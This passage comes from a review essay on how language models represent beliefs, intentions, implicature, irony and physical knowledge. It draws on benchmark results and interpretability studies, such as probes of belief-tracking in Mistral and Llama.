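Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated the first-person task with ten models whose weights are public, including Qwen 3.5, which came out in 2026. They replaced "believe" with other expressions and added instructions about fact-checking. These are the average results for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain":

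| Instruction | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% |
| Must check facts | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| May check facts | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Must not check facts | 94.5% | 80.7% |

All three instructions mention "the user's stated belief", so the improvement in the last row can't come only from reminding the model that the question is about a belief. Nguyen and Salim conclude that models can do the task but confuse it with deciding whether the claim is true.

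The results for doubt support this explanation. When the user wrote "I seriously doubt that X. Do I seriously doubt that X?", the pattern reversed. The models were right 69.1% of the time when X was false and 54.4% when it was true. They answered yes more often when the user was right to doubt the claim, as they would if they were judging whether the user was right.

The largest gap between true and false claims, 50 percentage points, was for "I vaguely remember that X". The researchers counted only "yes" as correct. But "remember" is factive, and many people would say that you can't remember something that never happened. So a model that answered "no" when X was false may still have understood the verb.

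The researchers also examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When a model checked the facts in its reasoning, it answered correctly on 25.1% of false claims, compared with 75.8% when it didn't. To test the cause more directly, the researchers reduced the models' attention to the claim while the models wrote their answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%, and the model could still check the same claims almost as well when asked to. The other nine models improved little or not at all.

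Newer models were not always better. When the verb was "believe", Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs, while the larger of two mid-sized Qwen 3.5 models acknowledged only 33%. This Qwen model reached 96% when told not to check facts, so it could understand the belief report but had been judging whether the belief was true.

Developers may have caused the problem by training models to correct errors, but this is less certain. Du and colleagues found that models with post-training were less likely than base models to accept false claims, which fits that explanation. But Nguyen and Salim tested only models with post-training, so they couldn't tell whether post-training made the confusion worse. They also didn't test the leading commercial models.

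In ordinary use, a model can acknowledge a belief and also correct it. It could reply, "Yes, you believe that, but it isn't true." KaBLE allows only the answers "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". Still, the difference between what a person believes and what is true matters in some jobs. An assistant that took notes for a psychiatrist, for example, would be of little use if it left out a patient's false beliefs.

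### What a player in a maze believes

A model can answer KaBLE's belief questions by matching the words in the question to those in the statement before it. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, studied reports of beliefs that nobody had stated. People watched animations of a player trying to reach one of four gems in a maze. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys were in closed boxes. At several points, participants rated how likely statements such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty" were to be true.

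In one animation, the player first walks away from box 3. People thought it fairly likely that the player believed the box was empty, since otherwise it would have been worth checking. The player then opens box 2, finds nothing and heads back towards box 3. People became less confident that the player believed box 3 was empty, or had believed so at the start, since the player might only have thought that box 2 was a better choice.

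The researchers built a program that reasons in a similar way, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, beliefs) × P(goal, beliefs)

The program calculates how likely a sensible player would be to make the observed moves given each possible combination of goal and beliefs. A small language model translates each English statement into a logical formula, and the program calculates how well the formula fits the beliefs it has inferred. The program treats "the player knows that *p*" as true if the player believes *p* and *p* is true. The researchers acknowledge that people may also expect someone who knows something to have a good reason for believing it.

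The program's scores correlated at 0.76 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.40 when the program assumed that players didn't plan ahead, and to 0.10 when it assumed that their beliefs were always true. GPT-4o's best result was 0.52, even though the researchers gave it pictures, a written account of the player's moves and people's ratings of other statements about the same animation. It often gave high ratings to statements that people considered unlikely. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 0.23.

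Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The program also had advantages, because the researchers built the rules of the maze into it and adjusted its settings to fit people's ratings. The experiment is better evidence about people, who seem to interpret a statement about someone's beliefs by considering what that person is trying to do.

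### An implied answer

Speakers often convey something they don't say, which Grice called an implicature. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, give an example in which Bo asks Aya whether she needs help with anything, and she answers, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Her words are literally only about Cai, but Bo assumes that she is trying to answer his question. Her remark answers it only if she means that he could help by buying the drinks.

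Aya can take the suggestion back by adding, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now." She hasn't contradicted herself, because she never said that Bo should buy anything. But she would contradict herself if she said, "Ana knows that the shop is shut, though it's open."

The researchers collected 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that cancels or weakens it. Ninety people rated how likely the implied statements were, and models judged whether they were true or false. The table shows how often people and the best model for each type recognised the implicature:

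| Type of implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 100% | 100% |
| Implied causes in news articles | 90% | 94% |
| Short invented or scripted dialogues | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive because two models also got every item right without seeing the sentence that carried the implicature. In one item, a speaker says that some places "nail them for tax", which implies that not all places do. A reader could guess that this was probably true without knowing what the speaker said.

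For the telephone conversations, the researchers also counted how often people and models recognised an implicature and then became less confident of it after the follow-up. In one conversation, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", implying that the family plays golf near home, and then adds that the house is taking up their time. Across these conversations, people did both 72% of the time, and the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, did both 40% of the time.

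However, the real gap between people and models may be smaller, because the researchers scored them differently. They counted people as recognising an implicature if they rated it above their own average, while a model had to give it a probability above 50% of being true. A careful reader might think it quite plausible that the family plays golf but still hesitate to call it true. The researchers also estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from only ten answers to each question, so they could have missed small changes in it.

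People find some implicatures much harder than others. In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) tested 20 people, who understood 99.2% of sarcastic remarks. They did worst on roundabout descriptions of causes, understanding 79.2% of them. An example is calling intruders "the reason behind the passing of the victims" instead of saying that the intruders killed the victims.

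### An indirect request

Suppose Ana writes to an email assistant, "I don't seem to have the baker's March invoice." She is describing her inbox, but she wants the assistant to find the invoice and send it to her. To respond well, the assistant has to infer this from the fact that she mentioned the problem.

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, describe theories in which a listener infers the speaker's intention from the words by assuming that the speaker is balancing clarity against politeness. They doubt that text often explains what indirect requests mean. But a model might learn their meaning by predicting replies, as the octopus could with sarcasm, because the reply to a message like Ana's would often have the invoice attached.

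*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models' interpretations with people's, using prompts that implied a request for information, a request for action or a feeling. GPT-4o's answers closely followed the pattern of people's answers for all three kinds of prompt, while smaller models did less well.

As with beliefs, a model may understand an indirect request and still fail to act on it correctly. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested three models, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6, on requests reworded in various styles, using two systems that search or manage email. Indirect wording reduced performance in all six combinations of model and system, and the reduction was statistically significant in five. Formal and ungrammatical wording each had a significant effect in only two. GPT-5.6 Terra did best with the original requests but was more sensitive to changes of style and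 dialect than Kimi K2.6.

The models may have failed for reasons other than misunderstanding what users wanted. Indirect wording removed the original main verb from 16% to 40% of requests, depending on the test. Ana's version, unlike "Forward me the baker's March invoice," doesn't name the action. It may therefore give the system fewer useful words to search for, or leave it unclear whether she wants a copy of the invoice or just wants to know if it arrived.

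Conventions also differ between languages. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) tests models on indirect remarks that accompany pictures, in English and Korean. Among models with public weights, those adapted to Korean lost less accuracy as the remarks became more indirect. The researchers think many of the errors occurred because models failed to apply social and cultural conventions. If they are right, a model may infer intentions better in languages and communities that are well represented in its training text.

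### An ironic remark

Irony depends on the hearer recognising that the speaker doesn't mean the words literally. Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, used a story about two opera singers, Amy and Cathy, who often sing off key while the audience whispers and chuckles. Afterwards, Amy tells Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." Amy believes it went badly and expects Cathy to realise this.

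In another version, Amy says the same words to a strict director who may dismiss singers for mistakes. She again says something she knows is false, but this time she wants her listener to believe it. Her words conflict with the facts in the same way in both versions, so a reader has to consider what she wants the listener to think.

The researchers wrote 14 versions of each of ten stories and tested them in Chinese on 300 people and ten model set-ups, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4:

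| Question | People | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| What does the speaker believe? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| What does the speaker want the listener to think? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| What will the listener think? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| What does the speaker expect the listener to think? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

In Guo and colleagues' study, the models did better than people on all four questions about beliefs and intentions, and worse only when deciding whether to call a remark ironic. The researchers conclude that models rely on spotting a conflict between a remark and its context, and only simulate an understanding of irony. But the four questions matter more than the one about irony for judging whether models can infer what speakers think and want.

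A rough calculation also suggests that the models did more than spot conflicts. In four of the 14 versions, Amy speaks to the director or to a friend who missed the show. If the correct answer in these versions is that she wants to give a good impression, a model that answered that she doesn't whenever the show went badly would be right in at most ten of the 14, or 71%. The models averaged 83.6% on that question.

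Some of the expected answers were debatable, since people gave them only three-quarters of the time on the irony questions, although people in Kang's experiment understood nearly all the sarcastic remarks. In one of the opera stories, Amy sings well and Cathy goes off key. Amy's remark might be mocking Cathy, consoling her or sincerely praising the evening as a whole. GPT-4 had already done better than people on the irony questions in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, by Strachan and colleagues, so the models' lower average here may depend on which remarks the researchers chose and which models they included.

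## Whether models learn about minds and material objects differently

When Rivière and colleagues followed a model through pretraining, it learned to report where the wine was before it learned to predict where David would look for it. The first question was easier because the story states where the wine is, while a reader has to infer what David believes. The order in which the model learned them therefore may not count against Rathje's view that language models reason over human intentions and attitudes and not simply over material objects.

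### A mind between the world and the text

A message about a closed shop, unlike a photograph of it, usually depends on somebody's belief about the shop. Call the state of the world *W*, the writer's state of mind *M* and the text *X*. Suppose the world affects the text only by affecting the writer's mind:

*W* → *M* → *X*

A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

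I(*W*; *X*) ≤ I(*M*; *X*)

I(*A*; *B*) is the mutual information between *A* and *B*, or how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information needed to settle the toss of a fair coin. According to the inequality, a text can't carry more information about the world than about its writer's mind.

An invented example gives an idea of the numbers. A fair coin lands where a writer can only just see it, and his belief about it is right 90% of the time. What he writes matches his belief 80% of the time, because he sometimes jokes or makes a typing error. The text matches the coin if both steps go right or if two errors cancel out, which has a probability of

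0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

When there are two equally likely possibilities and the text matches the truth with probability *p*, the text carries this many bits:

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

That comes to 0.28 bits about the writer's belief (*p* = 0.8) and 0.17 bits about the coin (*p* = 0.74).

But a language model learns from many writers. Suppose 25 people see the same coin and each write down the result, making mistakes independently. Each text is right only 74% of the time, but the majority is right 99.5% of the time. The texts reveal much less about what any particular writer believed. Even if a reader knows for certain that the coin landed heads, the best guess is that every writer believed it was heads, and this is wrong for about one writer in ten. The same guess is best for a writer who wrote "tails", because there is only a 31% chance that he believed it.

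The inequality still holds for the 25 minds taken together. But it reverses for a single mind, since the pooled texts are a better guide to the coin than to what any one writer thought. Pooling helps with whatever many writers have in common, whether that is a fact about the world, such as the boiling point of water, or a fact about people, such as that most of them disapprove of lying. So the relevant distinction is between what is shared and what is peculiar to one person, and minds include both. Pooling also depends on the writers' independence. If 24 of the 25 had copied the other one, the majority would be right only 74% of the time.

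Some text never passes through a mind. A weather station can publish readings without anyone forming a belief about them, and these readings carry more information about the temperature than about what anybody thinks. The inequality also does not establish how easily a model can extract the information. For example, a diary written in code may contain a lot of information about its author that no reader can extract.

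The theorem by Liu and colleagues about prediction and hidden concepts doesn't treat minds as a special case either. It applies to a feeling in the same way as to a topic. They note that different combinations of emotions can lead to the same expressed sentiment.

### Learning the verb "think"

Another reason to expect text to be a good source for some mental concepts is that nobody can see thinking the way a child can see a ball when a parent says "ball". In 1999 Jane Gillette, Lila Gleitman and colleagues showed adults silent videos of mothers playing with their young children. A beep marked each moment when the mother had said a certain word, and the adults tried to guess the word. They often guessed the nouns but almost never guessed verbs such as "think". They did much better with these verbs when they could read the mothers' sentences with nonsense words in place of the real ones, so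 that only the grammar remained.

Grammar helps because "think" can introduce a whole proposition. We can say "Ana thinks that the shop is shut" but not "Ana kicks that the shop is shut". Anna Papafragou, Kimberly Cassidy and Gleitman tested this cue in 2007 by asking children and adults to guess the meanings of invented verbs. People were more likely to guess that a verb was about a mental state if the scene involved someone with a false belief, but sentence structure was the more reliable cue, and the two together worked best. In *Hard Words* (2005), Gleitman, Papafragou and colleagues had argued that children learn such verbs late partly because they first need enough grammar to use this evidence.

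A language model gets an enormous amount of this evidence, so it should be at less of a disadvantage in learning "think" than in learning "kick", where seeing somebody kick helps so much. However, sentence structure only narrows down a verb's possible meanings. "Say" and "know" fit the same sentences as "think", so a learner needs other evidence to tell them apart.

The adults in these experiments already knew what thinking was and only had to work out which word referred to it. A model trained from scratch has to learn the concept as well as the word, and the experiments don't show that sentence structure is enough for that.

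### What goes without saying

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, so text is a distorted record of how common things are. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013. They pointed out that "murdered" was several times as common as "blinked" in a huge collection of web text. A system that estimated how often things happen from word counts alone would rate murder as more common than blinking.

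The bias probably leaves more unsaid about objects than about minds. If Ana drops a loaf, she has no reason to write that it fell downwards, because every reader knows that dropped things fall. But her friend can't see her thoughts, so if she wants him to know that she took him for a customer, she has to tell him. People also write a good deal about their disagreements over one another's motives.

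Writers leave out obvious mental states too. No one reports that a shopper believes the shop exists, and a novelist may describe a slammed door and let readers infer that somebody is angry. A model can also sometimes infer an unstated physical fact, as with the floor of the bakery. So reporting bias is a reason to expect gaps in a model's physical knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model knows less about objects than about people.

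### Whether text can supply grounding

Grounding connects words to the things they stand for, through perception, action or some other causal route. Someone who has smelled roses and been pricked by one has grounded the word "rose" in both experiences. According to theories of grounded cognition, such experiences are part of having the concept, so someone who has only read about roses has an incomplete concept of them.

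Text might provide grounding indirectly. Ana wrote her message partly because she saw the shop's closed shutters, so a model trained on the message has a causal link to the shop through what she saw. Whether that link can give the model's words a meaning is part of the dispute about reference. Experiments can investigate how much of what people learn by perception a reader could recover from their words.

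Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) write in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that people born with limited vision can represent colour concepts and respond to them much as sighted people do. However, these people have other senses, which a text-only model lacks.

Some text-only models have also recovered the layout of the colours. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how such models internally arrange colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people, and the two partly agreed. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on the activity of Llama 2 models as they processed names, and the probes could estimate where a place was and when a historical figure lived. Writers mention which towns are near each other and who met whom, and together these facts limit where each town could be and when each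 person could have lived.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence about ordinary objects. The researchers gave language models a description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and asked for the word. Llama 3 70B produced exactly the intended word 79.5% of the time with one worked example and 89.5% with 24. The researchers also tried to mislead the model by pairing the description in question with a meaningless label. When that was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word, so it wasn't just repeating whatever it had last seen.

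The researchers then used the model's internal representations of the objects to predict people's judgements. In one task, people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Although the model had learned from text, its representations predicted the choice 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 43.5%. A method that gives each sense of a word its own list reached 49.7%, so the language model's advantage over the best simple alternative was small.

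These studies mainly concern relations, such as which colours are alike and which towns are close together. A model could get all these relations right without having anything that corresponds to what red looks like. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) compares text-only models to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and she seems to learn something new when she first sees red.

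Lee and Lim tested models on the look and sound of language. In one task, a model read 50 sentences sorted into two groups by whether they contained a stray capital letter, and then had to sort new ones. In others, it had to identify rhymes or words that read the same backwards. Six text-only models averaged between 45% and 60% over ten such tasks, where guessing would give 50%, and neither more examples nor larger models of the same family helped much. GPT-4o, which was also trained on images, did far better.

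Lee and Lim could not explain GPT-4o's improvement. Lack of sight may not have been the main obstacle for the other models, because models receive whole tokens and don't directly get the letters inside them. A Braille reader who has never seen a capital letter would have no trouble finding one. The results, now several model generations old, may therefore reflect the format of the input more than a need for senses.

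### Social and physical knowledge in one test

In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, Anna Ivanova and colleagues presented a 2024 test that puts social and physical knowledge into the same format. Its 4,374 items use sentences that differ in one important detail. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, the piano will be on his right, but if he turns right, it will be on his left. A model that understands the scene should assign a higher probability to each outcome after the turn that causes it.

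The researchers tested 20 models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions, such as helping and deceiving, and on social properties. They did worst on physical relations and on spatial relations, such as left and right.

This looks like good evidence that text is a better source on people than on things. But EWoK has eleven domains, and choosing the extremes makes the division look neater than it is:

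- three are social (interactions, properties such as being boastful, and relations such as being someone's boss),
- one covers the properties of agents,
- five are about materials and physical objects (the properties and dynamics of materials, and the dynamics, interactions and relations of objects),
- one is about spatial relations, and
- one is about quantities.

The domain closest to belief is agent properties, which covers things such as believing, choosing and feeling, according to *GPT or BERT* (2024). It isn't one of the two domains the models knew best. Those two cover how people treat one another and what they are like, and knowing these things doesn't require working out what a particular person believes.

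The domains may also require different kinds of reasoning. A model has to work out where the piano is from Ali's position and update this when he turns. It may recognise that someone who carries a neighbour's shopping is helping only because people often write "help" near such descriptions. Ivanova and colleagues designed the items to separate knowledge of concepts from this kind of association, but no design can make reasoning about a left turn and reasoning about an act of kindness equally complicated. A social item with a comparable change of viewpoint would resemble a false-belief story, and models of that period often failed those.

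### Rating words

Xu, Peng and colleagues used a task that requires almost no reasoning. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the ratings with those of more than 4,000 people. Seven scales measure properties that aren't tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how large a thing it suggests. Six measure how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as smell, and five measure how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the torso.

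The researchers counted a model's ratings as human-like if they found no sign that the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. This is the number of scales on which each model met that standard:

| | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
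| All models | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. Xu, Peng and colleagues found that models with visual training agreed better with people on scales related to vision, which supports the idea that text leaves out some information. But visual training can't fully explain GPT-4's success. Gemini also had visual training but met the standard on none of the sensory scales, and GPT-4 also did best on the scales unrelated to the senses.

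Counting how many scales pass or fail also exaggerates some of the differences. In a second analysis, the researchers compared which words each model and each person treated as similar. The two OpenAI models agreed with people only slightly less on sensory ratings than on non-sensorimotor ones (effect size 0.13), but much less on motor ratings (1.87). The two Google models agreed with people much less on both sensory and motor ratings. The weakness in motor ratings is therefore the more dependable finding, since it appears in both companies' models. It also fits reporting bias, because people write about how flowers smell more often than about how they move their torsos when picking them.

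None of these scales measures whether a model can infer a belief or an intention. How exciting people find the word "flower" is a very general fact about people's reactions. A model could learn it from what thousands of people have written about flowers and still be unable to tell whether Ana likes the flowers on her table.

### Listing what comes to mind

Later models do well at rating words but poorly at a less structured task. In *The Grounding Gap* by Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), 21 models listed the properties or situations that came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People had done the same in earlier studies. The researchers sorted the answers for 293 words into four categories, including inner states (such as awe at a painting) and verbal associations (such as synonyms). They then checked, for example, whether each model mentioned emotions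 for the same words as people did.

These are the correlations with people's answers for three of the strongest models, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| | Senses and movement | Inner states and emotion | Social | Verbal association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Two groups of people (estimate) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

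No model averaged more than about 0.38, and larger models were not reliably better. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. They all gave too many verbal associations and too few inner states and emotions.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini matched people less closely on inner states than on the senses, and Claude matched them about equally well on both. These results don't fit the idea that text teaches models about minds more easily than about objects, which would predict the closest match on inner states. Models did best on the social category, as in EWoK, so knowledge of social life and knowledge of what people feel may need to be treated separately.

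It is less clear what the task shows about a model's knowledge. German speakers gave the human answers for these 293 words, while the models answered in English. However, a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result (a best average of 0.37, against 0.92 between people). Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated 0.87 between people, and here larger models did do better. On the 93 words in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing.

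So the models have much of the relevant knowledge, but when they answer freely they don't use it as people do. Someone asked about "justice" may remember being cheated, and a model has no such memory. The model might also have learned that written lists of properties normally read like dictionary entries. Post-training seems to contribute to the difference, since base models' answers were moderately closer to people's. However, the base models needed worked examples to do the task at all, and those examples may have influenced their answers.

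Ratings can also underestimate what a model contains. In two small Gemma 3 models, ratings on the sensory dimensions remained far below the human level. But Chlapanis and colleagues broke down the models' internal activity into simpler components and found some that tracked people's sensory ratings fairly well. The internal activity apparently carried sensory information that the models' ratings didn't reflect.

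### Learning physics from pictures

If a lack of perception explained the gaps in models' physical knowledge, training them on images should close the gaps. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested a more favourable case, in which a model could also interact with what it saw. Some psychologists think children learn how objects behave by playing with them, so the researchers had Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model that takes pictures and text as input, learn by trial and error with towers of coloured blocks. The model judged whether a tower was stable or chose how far to move a block, and received a reward that depended on the result. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on examples of correct answers.

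After 10,000 steps of training, the two copies correctly judged the stability of new towers of the kind each had practised on 94% and 97% of the time. But on photographs of real wooden towers, they were right only 60% and 59% of the time, which was below the human average and not far above guessing.

Changing the task had an even larger effect. A model that had learned to slide a displaced top block back to the centre scored almost 20 out of 20 on that task. It scored below zero when the block started on the ground beside the tower, although it again only had to move the block sideways to the centre, over a different distance. The model had evidently learned how to answer one kind of question rather than how blocks behave. Training by trial and error gave no clear advantage over training on correct answers.

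Even before this training, probes could decode a tower's stability from the model's activity. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has an ability it fails to use, but that may overestimate the model. They note that a few pixels along the middle of each picture are enough to tell whether a tower is stable, so a probe could succeed even if the model doesn't represent stability itself. They also used small models and updated only a small set of added weights, so larger models with more varied training might do better.

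More suitable training helps with spatial questions. *Supervise Relations, Not Answers* (2026) describes a training method that raised a model's average score on three spatial tests from 54% to 67%. The gains were mostly on questions about how things relate across time or from different viewpoints. EWoK's piano item is a text version of this kind of question.

The strongest recent models also still have trouble writing working programs that simulate physics. In *WorldSolver* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote simulations of moving fluids, cloth, ropes and other materials, and scored 48.7% and 46.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol led by 26 points on rods and strands, while Claude Opus 5 led by 24 points on cloth and shells. Most people who know how a tablecloth falls couldn't write such a program either, so the scores are weak evidence about everyday physical intuition. But their unevenness across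 materials suggests that "physical knowledge" is not a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

### Reading intentions from moving shapes

Many judgements about minds depend on physical knowledge, so it is hard to separate the two and compare them. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple moving shapes, and viewers described it as a story of chasing and bullying. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, made 500 animations in the same style. Two shapes of different sizes and strengths move around a walled space and push or pull objects. Viewers have to work out each shape's goal and whether the two are friendly, hostile or neutral.

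On 100 test animations, people identified the goals correctly 78% of the time and the relationships 89% of the time. The researchers also wrote a program that tries possible goals, simulates how shapes with those goals would move, and keeps the ones that best reproduce the animation. It did about as well as people in most kinds of scene. A version without the physics often identified that two shapes were ignoring each other, but in those scenes it identified their goals only 35% of the time. You can't tell whether a shape is trying to push an object to a corner without knowing whether it is strong enough to move the object.

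Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received no special training for the task, did worse than people and did particularly badly when both shapes wanted the same object in different places. Shapes competing in this way hold on to the object and move together, as two friends carrying it would, but the object jerks back and forth because they are pulling against each other. The researchers suggest that Gemini's poor grasp of physics may partly explain its errors about what the shapes wanted. Their own program had an advantage because they had built the rules of the simulated world into it.

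Stories require less physical reasoning because the writer has already described what happened in words such as "chased" and "helped". Readers still have to do some of it themselves. GPT-4, for example, made errors in stories about transparent containers, where a character's beliefs depend on what she can see through the plastic. Writers rarely state this because readers already know that people can see through clear materials.

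## What is found inside models: representations of beliefs, intentions and feelings

When a model predicts that David will look for the wine in the garage, it may have worked out what David believes or responded to the wording of the question. Researchers examine the model's internal activity to find out which.

A successful probe is weak evidence on its own. The story contains the information about David's belief, so any network that kept the story in some form would keep that information too. A more complicated probe is also more likely to have computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. An intervention can show that the model relies on the activity in question, although researchers may still be wrong about what that activity represents.

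### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processed the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned only to predict the next byte, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

The researchers then tried to classify film reviews as positive or negative using the network's 4,096 internal units. One unit alone classified 92.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. When the researchers fixed that unit at its positive extreme, the network wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" At the negative extreme it wrote complaints, though one of them began "Great little item."

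So the network had learned to detect whether reviewers were pleased, and it used this when writing. But it may have learned little more than which words go with praise. A simpler classifier that learned from labelled reviews which short word sequences were favourable scored 91.9% on the same test. The unit's value also rose and fell with the tone of each passage within a review, and it carried no information about what had pleased the reviewer.

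### Noor and the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs about particular facts. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the milk and trained probes to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it:

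| Did Noor see the swap? | "The milk pitcher contains…" | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | yes | no |
| no | oat milk | no | yes |

The probes read the activity of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. In Mistral 7B, many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most carried none about whether the main character believed it, but probes on a group of middle-layer heads identified the character's belief with over 80% accuracy.

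That figure means more than it may seem to. The probes were linear, so they could only give each piece of information a fixed weight and add up the results. Suppose a head carried just two facts, whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true. The truth of the statement is a reason to think Noor believes it if she saw the swap, and a reason to think she doesn't if she missed it. No fixed weight can do both jobs, so a linear probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. The better heads had apparently combined the two facts already. A more flexible probe could have combined them itself, and its success would then have shown much less about the model. (Zhu and colleagues tested every head, so picking out the best ones may have raised the figure slightly.)

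The researchers then pushed the activity of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions with two options. These are the percentages of correct answers about what characters believe:

| | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unaltered | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
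| Mistral, towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B, unaltered | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B, towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column matters most, because a model that did not use what the character saw would get one version right and the other wrong. Mistral's score in that column nearly doubled, while DeepSeek's hardly changed. The intervention therefore seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to choose answers that attribute a false belief, whether or not the character had one.

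Steering Mistral towards "the character believes it" had almost no effect, even though probes could read that belief from some attention heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger signals about what was true outweighed the change. A direction that works well for reading information from a model may therefore be useless for changing its behaviour.

The direction that worked for beliefs also made the models better at predicting what a character with a false belief would do. Accuracy rose from 30% to 40% in Mistral and from 48% to 57% in DeepSeek. These gains are small, but they suggest that each model uses some of the same information to report a character's belief and to predict behaviour from it.

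The "self" in the paper's title refers to the information about whether a statement is true in the story. Zhu and colleagues treat this information as the model's own belief. That is a bigger claim than saying the model tracks what is true in the story, because a reader can keep track of what is in Noor's pitcher without believing that Noor or the pitcher exists.

### How a model tracks who believes what

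Zhu and colleagues located information about beliefs but did not explain how the model produces it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama 3 70B, using very simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model seems to answer it in four steps:

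1. In layers 20 to 34, it marks the characters and objects by order of appearance. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, it attaches these markers to the drinks. The activity at "coffee" now includes the markers for the second character and the second object, along with a marker for the second drink.
3. The markers for Carla and the cup also reach the end of the question. There the model uses them to find the drink with matching markers, and retrieves "second drink".
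4. In layers 52 to 56, it uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where one copy of a number stays with the coat and the owner keeps the other. This suits a model that processes the story before the question, because the question determines which fact it will need.

To test the account, the researchers used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the model's activity at the end of this second prompt into the same place in the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, while copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer".

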